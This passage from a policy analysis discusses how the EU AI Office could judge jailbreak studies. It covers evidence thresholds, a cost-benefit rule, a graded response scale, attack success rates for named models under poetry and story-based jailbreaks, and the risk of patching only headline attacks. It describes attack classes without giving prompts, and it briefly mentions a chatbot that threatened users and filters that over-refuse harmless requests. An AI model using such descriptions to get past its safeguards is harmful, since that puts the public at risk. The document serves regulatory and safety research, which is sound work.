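The Volkswagen case most closely resembles what the AI Office could do with a strong jailbreak paper. The US regulators treated a small outside study as a reason to run their own tests, and then tested the company's fix. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, but unlike the US regulators, it has no certificate to withhold from a reluctant provider.

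Slow investigations are a bigger problem for AI because the products change faster. Volkswagen sold affected cars for years, and NK603 maize had not changed by the time the follow-up trial ended. But Anthropic replaced the filter on Claude Fable 5 within weeks of the Amazon report. If the AI Office took 16 months to reach a finding, the model the paper tested might no longer be on sale.

Tests of AI models are also much faster and cheaper than two-year feeding trials. EFSA had good reason to judge Séralini's paper on its methods first, since repeating the experiment properly would have taken years. The AI Office could often have an attack rerun in days, so it has less reason to dismiss an alarming paper just because its methods are weak.

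Regulators in the other fields could also rely on more settled measurements. The law limits NOx in grams per mile, and Thompson and colleagues compared their portable instruments with laboratory equipment. An attack success rate depends on the number of attempts and on who or what judges the answers, and no legal limit applies to it. In this respect, jailbreak results are closer to Séralini's tumour counts than to a recovered key, unless an expert can confirm that a particular answer is dangerous.

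EFSA could compare Séralini's group sizes with existing international test guidelines, which called for at least 50 animals of each sex per group in cancer studies. Critics still asked whether industry studies would have met the criteria that EFSA applied to the paper. The AI Office could expect the same complaint if it set its criteria after a controversial paper appeared. It would be in a stronger position if it published them beforehand and applied them equally to the provider's reply.

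### Could jailbreaks have difficulty ratings?

Regulators and AI companies have no agreed measure of how difficult a jailbreak is, but partial measures exist. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests. The time had risen from about ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later. One factor in Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks is how easily others could discover the attack. Neither is a full counterpart to the Common Criteria ratings, which combine several kinds of difficulty into a score that laboratories and certification bodies have agreed to use.

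The table is an illustration of how the chip factors might apply to jailbreaks. It is not an existing standard.

| Factor for chips | Possible equivalent for jailbreaks | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Hours of work to find an attack that works reliably | Automated tools can do much of the searching |
| Expertise | The skill needed to write or adapt the prompts | Anyone can copy a published prompt |
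| Knowledge of the design | What the attacker must know about the model and its filters | Outsiders often can't tell which filters are on |
| Number of chips | Number of attempts and accounts needed | The provider cannot limit attempts on a downloaded model |
| Equipment | Computing power and other AI models | The cost is often very low and keeps changing |

The most useful idea to borrow is to score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. A team might need weeks to find a jailbreak that someone with no expertise could then copy in a minute. A single score based on the team's effort would make such an attack look much less dangerous than it is.

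Once a prompt is public, repeating it would take almost no time, skill or equipment, so most published jailbreaks would get similarly low scores for repetition. Rewording a prompt slightly also takes little effort, whereas a new variant of a chip attack may require months in a laboratory. An expert group like JHAS would therefore have to rate classes of attack, using new prompts each time, because a list of individual prompts would soon be out of date.

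A rating for AI would also need a factor for how quickly the provider can fix the problem. A company that runs its model on its own servers may block an attack for every user within a day. A developer that has released a model's weights can improve the next version but cannot repair the copies people already have, much as Yubico could not repair the keys it had already sold.

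## How much evidence each regulatory decision should require

If a provider claims that nobody can get its model to explain how to make a nerve agent, one confirmed counterexample disproves the claim, however small the study. But one counterexample is very weak evidence of how often the safeguard fails or how much harm will follow. The AI Office would have to estimate both before restricting a model, and one study is rarely enough for that.

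### Disproof and estimation

A careful provider would make a weaker claim, for example that a filter fails on fewer than one in 1,000 harmful requests, including requests altered by an attacker. If the true failure rate were exactly one in 1,000, a test of 20 such requests would produce at least one failure only about 2% of the time (1 − 0.999^20), so one failure in 20 is strong evidence against the claim. One failure in 1,200 requests is not strong evidence, because a filter with that failure rate would fail at least once in about 70% of tests that size.

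Supporting a claim that a model's failure rate is low takes far more testing than refuting it. A provider would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, and even then only for the kinds of request it tested. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that a red team's failure to find a risk doesn't mean the risk is low, since flaws often escape testers who have little access or few resources. It adds that researchers have questioned whether red-teaming gives reproducible results, because the results depend heavily on who is in the team, what instructions they get and how many rounds of testing they do.

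Critics cannot infer from a skilled team's success what an ordinary criminal could do, and providers cannot infer from a clean result that their model is safe. If a study disproves a provider's claim, that is enough for the Office to require the provider to correct or explain it. Before taking a measure that would heavily burden the provider or its users, the Office also needs an estimate of the risk.

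### Whether to wait for better evidence

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so policymakers risk entrenching measures that don't work if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), added that waiting could make mitigation impossible if capabilities advanced suddenly.

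Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that calls for more evidence often make the dilemma worse. They say the available evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. A good record can also mislead, as when the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights helped engineers discount warnings before the launch that destroyed it. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent decades asking for more research to be done before anyone regulated them.

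In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wanted risks to meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopted "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues found the article's proposed milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, too vague for anyone to tell when policymakers had reached them.

Supporters of evidence-based policy also want rules that produce evidence, such as incentives to test models before release and legal protection for outside researchers, so the two sides agree more than this exchange suggests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises where AI researchers worldwide agree, likewise recommends that policymakers set up reporting systems that generate evidence.

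Casper and colleagues resolve much of the disagreement by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule on nutrition labels is a process rule. Thin evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. It is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce the missing evidence.

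Casper and colleagues distinguish process measures from substantive ones with new legislation in mind, but the distinction works just as well for individual decisions under an existing law. An information request about a jailbreak is a process measure and a withdrawal from the market is a substantive one, so it would make no sense to demand the same evidence for both. Their argument does understate the work that process measures create. It treats the burden of paperwork on companies as practically negligible, but the regulator's staff also have to read the answers, and the AI Office has few people to do it.

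### Precaution in EU law

EU law addresses the dilemma through the precautionary principle. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union mentions the principle only in Article 191, on the environment, but EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary, says that in practice it also covers consumer policy and human, animal and plant health. A jailbreak that gives out instructions for a nerve agent clearly concerns human health, but one that helps a thief empty bank accounts is harder to fit into these areas.

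The main guidance is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). Authorities may act before science has settled a question if they have identified a potentially dangerous effect, evaluated the available data, and found that the data don't allow them to determine the risk with sufficient certainty. A lack of proof of cause and effect does not justify inaction. Acting need not mean a ban, since the responses the Commission lists range from funding a research project to adopting a legally binding measure. The Commission also accepts that doing nothing is sometimes right.

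Any measure should be proportionate, consistent with measures in similar cases, and open to review as the science develops. It should also treat comparable situations alike, which matters when one attack works on several companies' models. If the Office restricted one provider's model because of a jailbreak, it would need an objective reason for not restricting a competitor's equally vulnerable model.

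The EU's courts set a minimum for the evidence a regulator needs in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99). The Council of the EU had withdrawn its authorisation of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, because resistance to the drug might pass from animals to people. Pfizer, the only producer, sued. According to Segnana's *Precautionary Principle* (2002), the EU's own scientific committee had seen no immediate risk. The Court of First Instance nevertheless upheld the ban in September 2002 (press release reprinted in Times Higher Education: *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*, 2002).

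The court, as quoted by Segnana, ruled that authorities do not need "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk is real, but cannot rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". They have to assess how probable the harm is and how serious it would be. The court may not have held the Council strictly to this. *Antibiotics, the Precautionary Principle and the Court in First Instance*, a commentary on the judgment, criticises the court for applying its own requirements leniently, including the requirement for a thorough risk assessment.

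A jailbreak paper can fall above or below the lower limit. The researchers have usually shown that the model answered, but it is often conjecture whether the answer would help anyone cause harm. An authority that restricted a model without examining that question would be vulnerable to challenge in court, even under a lenient reading of *Pfizer*.

### A rule for deciding

These ideas fit into a simple rule. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, H the harm that a measure would avoid if it is true, and C the cost of the measure. The regulator should act when

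p × H > C

or, put another way, when p is greater than C / H. A cheap measure against a serious harm needs only a small probability. An expensive measure against a modest harm needs near certainty.

A restriction can cause losses for users as well as for the company. A filter that blocks a weapons request may also block a chemistry student's homework. These losses don't all carry equal weight. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999) records that the court's president refused Pfizer's request to suspend the ban during the case, on the ground that economic interests cannot outweigh the protection of public health. Lost revenue should therefore be given less than its full weight when lives are at risk.

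If H is a pandemic, almost any p satisfies the rule, so a regulator could use a rumour to justify withdrawing every capable model. The court's ban on "mere conjecture" helps prevent this by keeping a risk out of the calculation until somebody has evidence for it.

To get p, the regulator can start with the odds it gave the claim before reading the study (the prior odds) and multiply them by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the study's result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the claim is false. The numbers in the following example are invented.

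Suppose a paper claims that a new attack gets dangerous and usable answers from a model on sale. Many such claims turn out to be exaggerated, so the regulator gives this one prior odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. It estimates that a study like this would report success 90% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds become 3 to 4, a probability of 43%.

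An independent team then repeats the test with new prompts and a different judge. The team chose its method in advance and promised to publish whatever it found, so the regulator puts the chance of a false success at only 18%. The likelihood ratio is 90 / 18, or 5. If the team confirms the result, the odds rise to 15 to 4, a probability of 79%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 8%.

Now suppose that restricting the model would cost €60 million and, if the claim is true, would avoid €100 million of harm. An extra filter would cost €20 million and avoid €80 million of harm. The table shows the expected benefit of each measure minus its cost.

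| Evidence so far | Probability | Extra filter | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | −€4 million | −€40 million |
| One study | 43% | +€14 million | −€17 million |
| Study and replication | 79% | +€43 million | +€19 million |

One study is enough to justify the filter but not the restriction. After the replication, the restriction also passes the rule, but the filter is still the better choice, which is why the Commission advises authorities in its guidance to consider less restrictive alternatives. If tests showed that the filter avoided only €20 million of harm, it would produce a net loss of about €4 million, and the restriction would be the better measure. Before restricting a model, a regulator therefore needs to know both whether the attack works and whether the fix does.

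Nobody can measure the prior precisely. A more sceptical official who started at 5% would reach 14% after the study and 44% after the replication, and would still reject the restriction. The calculation shows that the officials disagree about how often such claims are true, not about what this study found, but it doesn't settle that disagreement.

### Why some second studies count for less

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the studies' errors are independent. Suppose the second team had used the same judge as the first. If the first result was false because the judge misclassified harmless answers as dangerous, the second team would probably get the same false result. Its chance of a false success might then be 60% instead of 18%. The likelihood ratio would drop from 5 to 1.5, and the probability would rise from 43% to only 53%.

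Shared prompts cause a similar problem. If the first team kept the 20 prompts that worked best, a second team using those 20 would have the same selection bias. In the extreme case, the second team only scores the same saved responses with the same judge, so the ratio is 1 and the regulator gains no new evidence.

Testing many models does not remove this limitation from a large study. The 25 results that Bisconti and colleagues report are far from independent confirmations, because they share prompts and judges. The two sets of poems aren't independent either, since some of the hand-written poems served as style examples for the other set.

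### A graded scale

A regulator can't calculate likelihood ratios for every paper, but it could decide in advance what evidence each kind of response needs. Some AI companies already do something similar in their safety frameworks, where new evidence of a risk triggers a particular safeguard. The scale below illustrates how the AI Office might do the same. It does not describe the law, which in places lets the Office act on less evidence.

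| Step | Minimum evidence | Replication first? | When less is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the provider | A paper that names the model, explains the attack and reports success on requests linked to a systemic risk | No | A credible private warning about a severe risk |
| Add a test | A clear rise in success compared with the same requests without the attack, and a sample of answers checked by people | No, the new test serves as one | The attack is public and easy to copy |
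| Require an updated Model Report | The attack works on the current version with its usual safeguards on, and the report relies on the safeguard that failed | Yes, but the provider's own test counts | Experts confirm that even one answer is seriously dangerous |
| Open an evaluation | A credible result that the provider disputes, cannot explain or has not fixed | No, the evaluation provides it | The provider stalls, or someone is already using the attack |
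| Restrict the model | Tests with new prompts and a separate judge confirm a serious risk, and lesser measures would not be enough | Yes, by someone with no stake in the result | Severe, irreversible harm could follow within days |

Adding a test means asking the provider to include the attack class in its adversarial testing, or including it in the Office's own tests. Providers that haven't signed the Code would revise whatever risk assessment they use in place of a Model Report.

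An evaluation takes more resources than an updated report, but it doesn't need a replication first. Requiring proof beforehand would be circular, because the evaluation is meant to find out whether the result is true. The scale therefore requires replication for the two steps that assume the attack works, but not for the three that help determine whether it does.

Severity and urgency reduce the evidence required for different reasons. A more severe harm makes H larger, so a smaller probability is enough. Urgency increases the harm expected while waiting for another study. In the invented example, suppose the attack would cause €5 million of harm a month if the claim is true. At a probability of 43%, waiting a month for the replication adds about €2 million in expected harm, which is worth accepting to avoid a mistaken restriction that costs €60 million. If most of the harm could come in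 the first week, the replication would arrive too late to be useful.

In an emergency, the Office could impose a temporary restriction after one quick confirmation of its own. It should then set a date for reviewing the decision and say what evidence would end the restriction. The Commission's guidance ties provisional measures more to the state of the science than to a time limit, but a review date keeps a temporary measure from becoming permanent because nobody reviewed it.

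Urgency is a weaker reason to require less evidence when an open-weight model is already public. A restriction could stop new downloads from official sites and keep the model out of commercial products, but it would prevent less harm because nobody can recall the existing copies. Requiring less evidence makes much more sense before the model is released, when a delay of a few weeks can still prevent harm.

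### The poetry study on the scale

The study by Bisconti and colleagues easily justifies asking providers about their models. It names 25 models, explains the method, and includes prompts about systemic risks. One poem, about reviving a dangerous biological agent, got unsafe responses from 17 of the 25 models. The Office would do well to start with providers whose models carry systemic risk and did badly, and to ask about their current versions. Google would be high on the list because Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the hand-written poems.

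The study also justifies adding a test, which should cover unusual prose as well as verse. Verse raised the attack success rate so much, even on the prompts about indiscriminate weapons, that judging errors are unlikely to explain the whole increase. If the increase had been only five percentage points, the lack of published error rates for the judging would be a serious problem.

The study alone does not justify requiring an updated Model Report. The regulator would also need to learn from the provider whether the provider's filters stop the harmful answers and which safeguards its report relies on. If Google found that its current model still gave weapons instructions in response to new poems with every filter on, and its report relied on the model refusing, that would be enough to require an update without further academic work.

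The Office's decision to open an evaluation also depends on how providers reply. It would have little reason to open one if a provider sent its test results, its prompts and evidence of a working fix. If a provider replied only that it takes a multi-layered approach to safety, the Office could reasonably test those safeguards itself.

This evidence cannot justify a restriction. The study strongly supports the claim that verse affects refusals, because its results would be very surprising if verse had no effect. But it provides almost no evidence that the weapons answers were dangerous, and the likelihood ratio for that claim is close to 1. The judges did not check accuracy, so the results would look much the same whether the answers were accurate or nonsense.

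### Objections to the scale

The Office doesn't have to take the steps of this ladder in order, so the process is not generally too slow for AI. Three of the five steps need no replication, and the Office can question a provider while it prepares its own test. Legal procedure and staff shortages are more likely to cause delays, and lower standards of evidence would only partly help with either. The process is too slow, however, for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

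The more serious objection is that providers could game the scale. A company could block the published prompts before anyone tried to replicate the result, or delete the vulnerable version. It could also word its Model Report so vaguely that no attack would contradict it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because opposing lawyers may find the documents. A scale that depends on providers' own records gives them another reason to keep poor records.

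The Office can remove the incentive for most of these tactics. Its first letter could ask the provider to preserve the tested version and the relevant logs, and any replication should use prompts that the provider has not seen. If the provider did not answer properly by the deadline, the Office could treat that as grounds for an evaluation. Similarly, the Commission's guidance allows authorities to put the burden of proof on a producer in specific cases, though not as a general rule. Vague Model Reports are harder to deal with. The best response is probably to ask the provider, before any attack appears, what result would change its mind.

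Publishing the scale would show providers where the thresholds are, but keeping it secret would invite complaints like those EFSA faced over its criteria.

Finally, researchers should not have to supply more than a competent paper, which is the minimum for the first step on the scale. Evidence for the later steps comes from the provider, the Office or testers whom the Office pays. Most researchers get nothing for helping a regulator, and they may not have the time or money to replicate their own study, hire experts in chemical weapons and answer a company's lawyers. If the Office needs the original team's prompts or advice, it should pay for their time.

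Unknown researchers might still struggle to be heard. The Commission's guidance says that authorities should take account of minority scientific views if their holders have recognised "credibility and reputation". That may be sensible in toxicology, where checking a claim can take years, but the Office can check a jailbreak by running the attack. It should therefore send the provider the same first letter whether a working method comes from a student or a famous laboratory.

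## The risk of regulating by the latest attack

A regulator can ask about every credible jailbreak without making each one a test that models have to pass. If it judges models by the latest attack in the news, providers will work on that attack, and its success rate will fall even if the models are no safer against others. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

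### From headline to patch

The cycle starts when researchers publish an attack with a high success rate. Journalists cover it, politicians ask officials what they are doing about it, and the officials ask the providers. Each provider collects the published prompts, or writes similar ones, and trains its model to refuse them or adds a filter that detects them. It then reruns the attack and reports that the attack now almost never works. The officials have their answer, although nobody has checked whether the same harmful requests would succeed if disguised differently. The cycle restarts when another paper describes a new disguise.

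Everyone involved may be acting reasonably. A provider that left a well-known attack unfixed would look negligent, and a narrow fix may take only days, whereas nobody has worked out how to teach a model to recognise harmful intent in any wording.

Academic publishing speeds up the cycle. A researcher usually gains more from naming a new attack than from showing that an old one still works. Readers compare the new attack's success rate with earlier ones, which rewards generous test settings. One attack's reported 89% success rate, for example, relied on 392 responses per request. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, warn that widely publicised jailbreaks come to dominate test sets. Less visible techniques then get too little attention, and a model can look robust because it has learned to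 resist familiar jailbreaks.

Chance adds to the effect. Suppose ten teams each invent an attack that works half the time, and each team tests its attack on 20 prompts. The best of the ten results will average about 67%, and that attack is the most likely to make the news. When a provider retests it with new prompts, the rate will tend to drop back towards 50% even if the provider has changed nothing, and officials may mistake the drop for a fix.

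### Evidence from patched models

Some recent responses to jailbreaks fit this pattern. Google DeepMind responded to the poetry study by updating its filters to look past artistic language. Anthropic trained a new filter for Claude Fable 5 after Amazon's report. Anthropic's figure of more than 99% for that filter covers only the technique in the report.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested seven models for the AI safety group FAR.AI against a much wider range of attacks. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them already public, and tried 1,500 combinations, 1,000 chosen at random and 500 by an experienced red-teamer. They wrote new prompts because they expected providers to have blocked widely circulated ones, but expected the underlying techniques to still work. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75%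 of the requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

In biology, ten of the red-teamer's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, and none were for its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as the older model or worse. An official who had asked only about biological weapons would have seen complete success. Because the improvement was limited to a subject rather than a technique, it supports the account of the cycle only indirectly.

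Claude Fable 5 is a partial counterexample. Timm and colleagues tested it about two weeks after Anthropic restored it with the new filter and found no universal jailbreaks. The filter probably doesn't explain this, because they found none for Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 either. But a company can evidently patch a famous attack and have a model that also resists many others. A direct test of the cycle would measure resistance to other attacks before and after a patch, and none of these cases includes both measurements.

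### The same models under a second attack

The laboratory behind the poetry study has also produced better evidence on whether resistance to one attack carries over to another. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (January 2026), Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues reported hiding harmful material in 40 short science-fiction stories and asking models to analyse the plots. They tested the 25 models from the poetry study and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The stories had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 71.3%, compared with the 62% reported for the hand-written poems.

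| Model | ASR, hand-written poems | ASR, stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50% | 57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 65% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 86% |

The paper's text gives a range of 35% to 57% for OpenAI's models on the stories, but its table lists gpt-oss-20b at 77%. Neither gpt-oss model had resisted the hand-written poems, so among OpenAI's models the contrast between poems and stories is in the GPT-5 family. If a regulator had set a limit of 10% for poems, the three GPT-5 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 would have passed, but all four would have far exceeded the same limit on the stories.

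However, the poems were a good guide to which models were weaker than others. The four models that did best on the poems also did best on the stories, and across the 25 models the two sets of success rates have a correlation of about 0.91. But the poem results badly underestimated how often the strongest models would fail on the stories.

One group wrote both sets of prompts by hand, withheld them, and used the same three AI judges, so some of the agreement between the studies may come from their shared method. The researchers report no plain-prose results for the requests used in either the stories or the hand-written poems. Three tables are labelled as covering only the ten best-performing prompts, although their figures are close to the averages for all 40. If the labels are correct, 71.3% overstates how well a typical story worked.

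Published defences have the same weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks adapted to 12 of them. The success rates were above 90% against most of the defences, although the original tests of the majority had found rates near zero.

### Fixed tests in China

China has written fixed tests into a national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists 31 types of risk, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. It describes three banks of test questions, which testers should update at least once a month.

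| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The 90% figure is a requirement in the main text, while the two refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods. CSET's English translation of this version of the standard is dated May 2026. In an introductory note, CSET writes that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

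These tests have advantages. Every provider faces the same thresholds, which don't change in response to headlines. A company also can't pass with a model that refuses everything, because the model has to answer most ordinary questions on subjects such as Chinese history, ethnicity and gender.

But a model can pass while answering 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and an attacker needs only one useful answer. The instructions for testing outputs also don't require anyone to reword the questions as a jailbreaker would. That matters because a model can do well on plain prompts and badly on the same prompts in verse, as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max did in the poetry study. The study used different questions from the Chinese standard, so it doesn't show whether Qwen3-Max meets that standard.

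Monthly updates help only if the new questions are disguised in new ways. The standard also suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it. This is sensible engineering, but if the same questions appear in the official assessment, a high score may mean only that the model has learned them.

### An attempt at a shared test

*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes version 0.5 of a benchmark meant to measure resistance to jailbreaks directly. Testers give a system ordinary harmful prompts, then apply a standard set of common attacks, and score both sets of answers with the same judge. The difference between the two scores is called the "resilience gap". Of 39 text models, 35 got a lower safety grade under attack. The average score fell by about 20 percentage points for the text models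 and by 25.27 points for five systems that also accept images.

Comparing each system with itself is better than reporting a success rate alone, because it separates the effect of the attack from the model's ordinary failures. The announcement also reports that a tactic that worked well on one system often worked poorly on another. An average over all attacks can therefore hide a serious weakness to one of them.

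Regulators could not have used the first results, in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, to question a particular provider, because the benchmark does not name the systems. In February 2026, Maple and colleagues, who were preparing the next version, chose not to publish comparative scores because they had not yet measured how the judge's accuracy varied between types of attack.

That caution was justified, but it takes time. MLCommons had planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026, but in June it still listed the v0.5 draft on its website. People from Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations contributed to the methods paper. They bring expertise that no regulator has, but some work for companies whose models the benchmark may test, so an official test would need an independent body to make the final choices.

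### The case for following headlines

Publicised attacks deserve some priority. Unskilled people are most likely to copy a jailbreak they have read about, so blocking it reduces risk even if the fix is narrow. New attacks also provide material for better tests. Timm and colleagues took most of their 67 techniques from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and MLCommons invites researchers to submit new attacks for future versions of its benchmark.

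Some of these attacks have also exposed weaknesses that extend well beyond the original prompts. Work on the poems led the same laboratory to test the stories, and the researchers now argue that both belong to a broad class of attacks that filters cannot block pattern by pattern. A regulator that relied only on an approved list of tests could have missed the whole class. Similarly, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official laboratory test for years before an outside study exposed their high emissions on the road.

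Reacting to every newly reported attack also harms people, largely those who have done nothing wrong. A filter that treats verse as suspicious will hinder people who write poetry. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a hastily trained filter blocks 99% of the harmful requests but also 1% of the harmless ones. In a million requests, it would block 99 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones on any popular service, so even a small error rate affects many people.

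If officials ask only whether the attack still works, providers have little reason to measure how often their models refuse harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests on similar subjects that it answers. If the index counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would rank first. The index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, so it leaves out many borderline requests on which people disagree about what a model should do.

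The EU has no equivalent of China's 5% limit for general-purpose models. When a provider reports a fix, the AI Office could still ask how often the attack now works and how many more legitimate requests the model refuses.

### Four remedies compared

A regulator could use several methods to learn from new attacks without changing its rules after each one. The comparison below is illustrative and does not describe EU law.

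| Remedy | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements by attack class | A fix has to work on new prompts as well as published ones | Somebody has to decide where each class begins and ends |
| Undisclosed tests, renewed regularly | Providers cannot train on the questions | Outsiders cannot check the questions, and scores from different editions are hard to compare |
| Adaptive testing with a stated budget | It comes closest to what a determined attacker would do | It is expensive, and the result depends on the testers' skill |
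| Scheduled reviews with an emergency route | Staff do not have to react to every headline | A dangerous attack may wait if officials misjudge it |

Maple and colleagues sort single-prompt jailbreaks into four families: those that reword a request, those that encode it, those that use open pressure or role-play, and those that assemble it from parts. Verse would probably count as rewording and the stories as something else, so a requirement that covered only rewording would have missed the stories. Regulators should therefore require results for every family. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, proposes that companies publish attack success rates by family with each new model.

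Timm and colleagues have written a minimum standard along these lines. Under it, providers should use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of their 67 techniques, alone or combined, reliably gets a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. They stress that a model can meet this standard and still be insecure. Long conversations and attacks through documents or web pages need their own classes because the four families don't cover them.

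**Undisclosed tests.** The security company Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so they stay out of training data, and it draws its attacks from public competitions. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for new models soon after release. In November 2026, a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

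A regulator that used secret questions would have to let providers contest the results. It could publish questions when it retires them, if they are safe to release, and carry others over to the next edition so that scores remain comparable. It could also use secret prompts from the same class of attack to check whether a provider's fix was too narrow.

In an adaptive test, the testers study each refusal and change the attack in response. Given enough time, they may break almost any model, so a pass or fail result alone means little. The regulator should state the testing budget in advance, for example one week for two experts with €5,000 of computing, and report how far the testers got.

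Timm and colleagues express robustness as the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, which they estimate at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a lower bound for those models. They did not use adaptive attacks, which would have cost too much across so many combinations and requests.

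A random search that finds no universal jailbreak can still miss many. If 1,000 random combinations of techniques include none, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3% (with 95% confidence). The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so about 300,000 of those combinations might still work. On Grok and Gemini, random search found the same weak areas as the expert's combinations. A regulator could therefore use random search to screen all models with little effort and save adaptive testing for those that pass.

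An expert group could meet every three months, for example, to decide whether each new attack belongs to an existing class, needs a new one, or adds nothing. Most papers could wait for the next meeting, but urgent cases would need a faster route, with criteria the regulator had published beforehand. China has separate guidance for emergencies. According to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, in September 2025 a national standards committee adopted a guide to classifying, grading and handling security incidents in generative AI services.

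A new industry proposal could help identify the urgent cases. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers, wants to grade jailbreaks by what the attacker gains, how widely the attack works and how easy it is to use. The proposal is modelled on CVSS, the system security teams use to score software flaws. The regulator or an independent expert should assign the grades, because a provider has an interest in a low score.

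Under such criteria, the poetry study could have waited for the next scheduled review, because it did not establish that any of the answers were accurate enough to be dangerous. Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 would have been harder to classify, because Anthropic argued that weaker models could do the same things. Grading the attack would have required someone to compare Claude Fable 5 with those models, but it would not have settled the dispute.
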